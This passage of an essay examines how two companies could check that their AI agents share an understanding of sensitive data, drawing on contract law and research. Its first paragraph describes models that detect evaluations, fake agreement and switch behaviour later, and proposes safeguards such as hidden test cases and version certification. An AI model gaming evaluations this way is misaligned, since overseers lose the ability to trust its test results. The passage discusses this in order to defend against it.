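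Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly. In early 2026, they thought current systems probably couldn't fake agreement and switch later. The companies shouldn't rely on that, because Choi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that strong models can detect an evaluation and adjust their answers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random timing and withheld test cases as safeguards. The companies could also mix test records into ordinary work and compare the courier's log of actual disclosures with its agent's verdicts. The courier could still pass every test with one model and run another, so a certificate should name the model version, and the courier should have to prove which version it uses.

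### How people make agreements without identical concepts

People sign contracts without running any of these tests. *Alignment Games* (2026), which studies how people and AI systems repair misunderstandings, argues that collaborators need only enough agreement for their task. Differences in their concepts matter only if they affect what the collaborators do together.

When such a difference does cause a dispute, a contract can still work, because a judge can decide what the words mean without making the parties' concepts match. In a 1960 case in New York, a buyer said "chicken" meant young birds fit for frying, while the seller said it covered any chicken. The court ruled for the seller because the contract's wording was broad enough to include older birds. English courts ask what a reasonable person who knew the context would have understood the words to mean, and they can prefer the reading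 that makes more commercial sense.

Contracts also leave gaps, whether on purpose or by accident. *Law Informs Code* (2022) notes that lawyers often fill them with standards such as "reasonable", and argues that nobody could write a complete contract for an AI system because its training can't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) stresses that incomplete contracts work for people because courts supply missing terms and those who break the rules may have to pay damages or lose valuable relationships.

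The retailer and the courier have much of this support. They are companies, so a court can interpret their agreement and make the courier pay, which gives the courier a reason to correct its agent. They can also define terms in advance. *Beyond Message Passing* recommends shared vocabularies in which each concept has a stable identifier, along with versioned mappings that auditors can check. The companies could list health, whereabouts and payment details as sensitive, which would settle whether the hospital note is sensitive and leave fewer records to judgment.

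But these remedies depend on someone noticing the breach. The retailer may never learn that the courier's agent forwarded the note, and an agent can make thousands of disclosures before the first complaint. Damages also can't undo a disclosure once a subcontractor knows that a customer is in hospital. The companies could require the retailer's approval for every disclosure to a new recipient. If the courier's agent asked only when it was in doubt, it would never ask about records that it was confident were harmless but the retailer considered sensitive.
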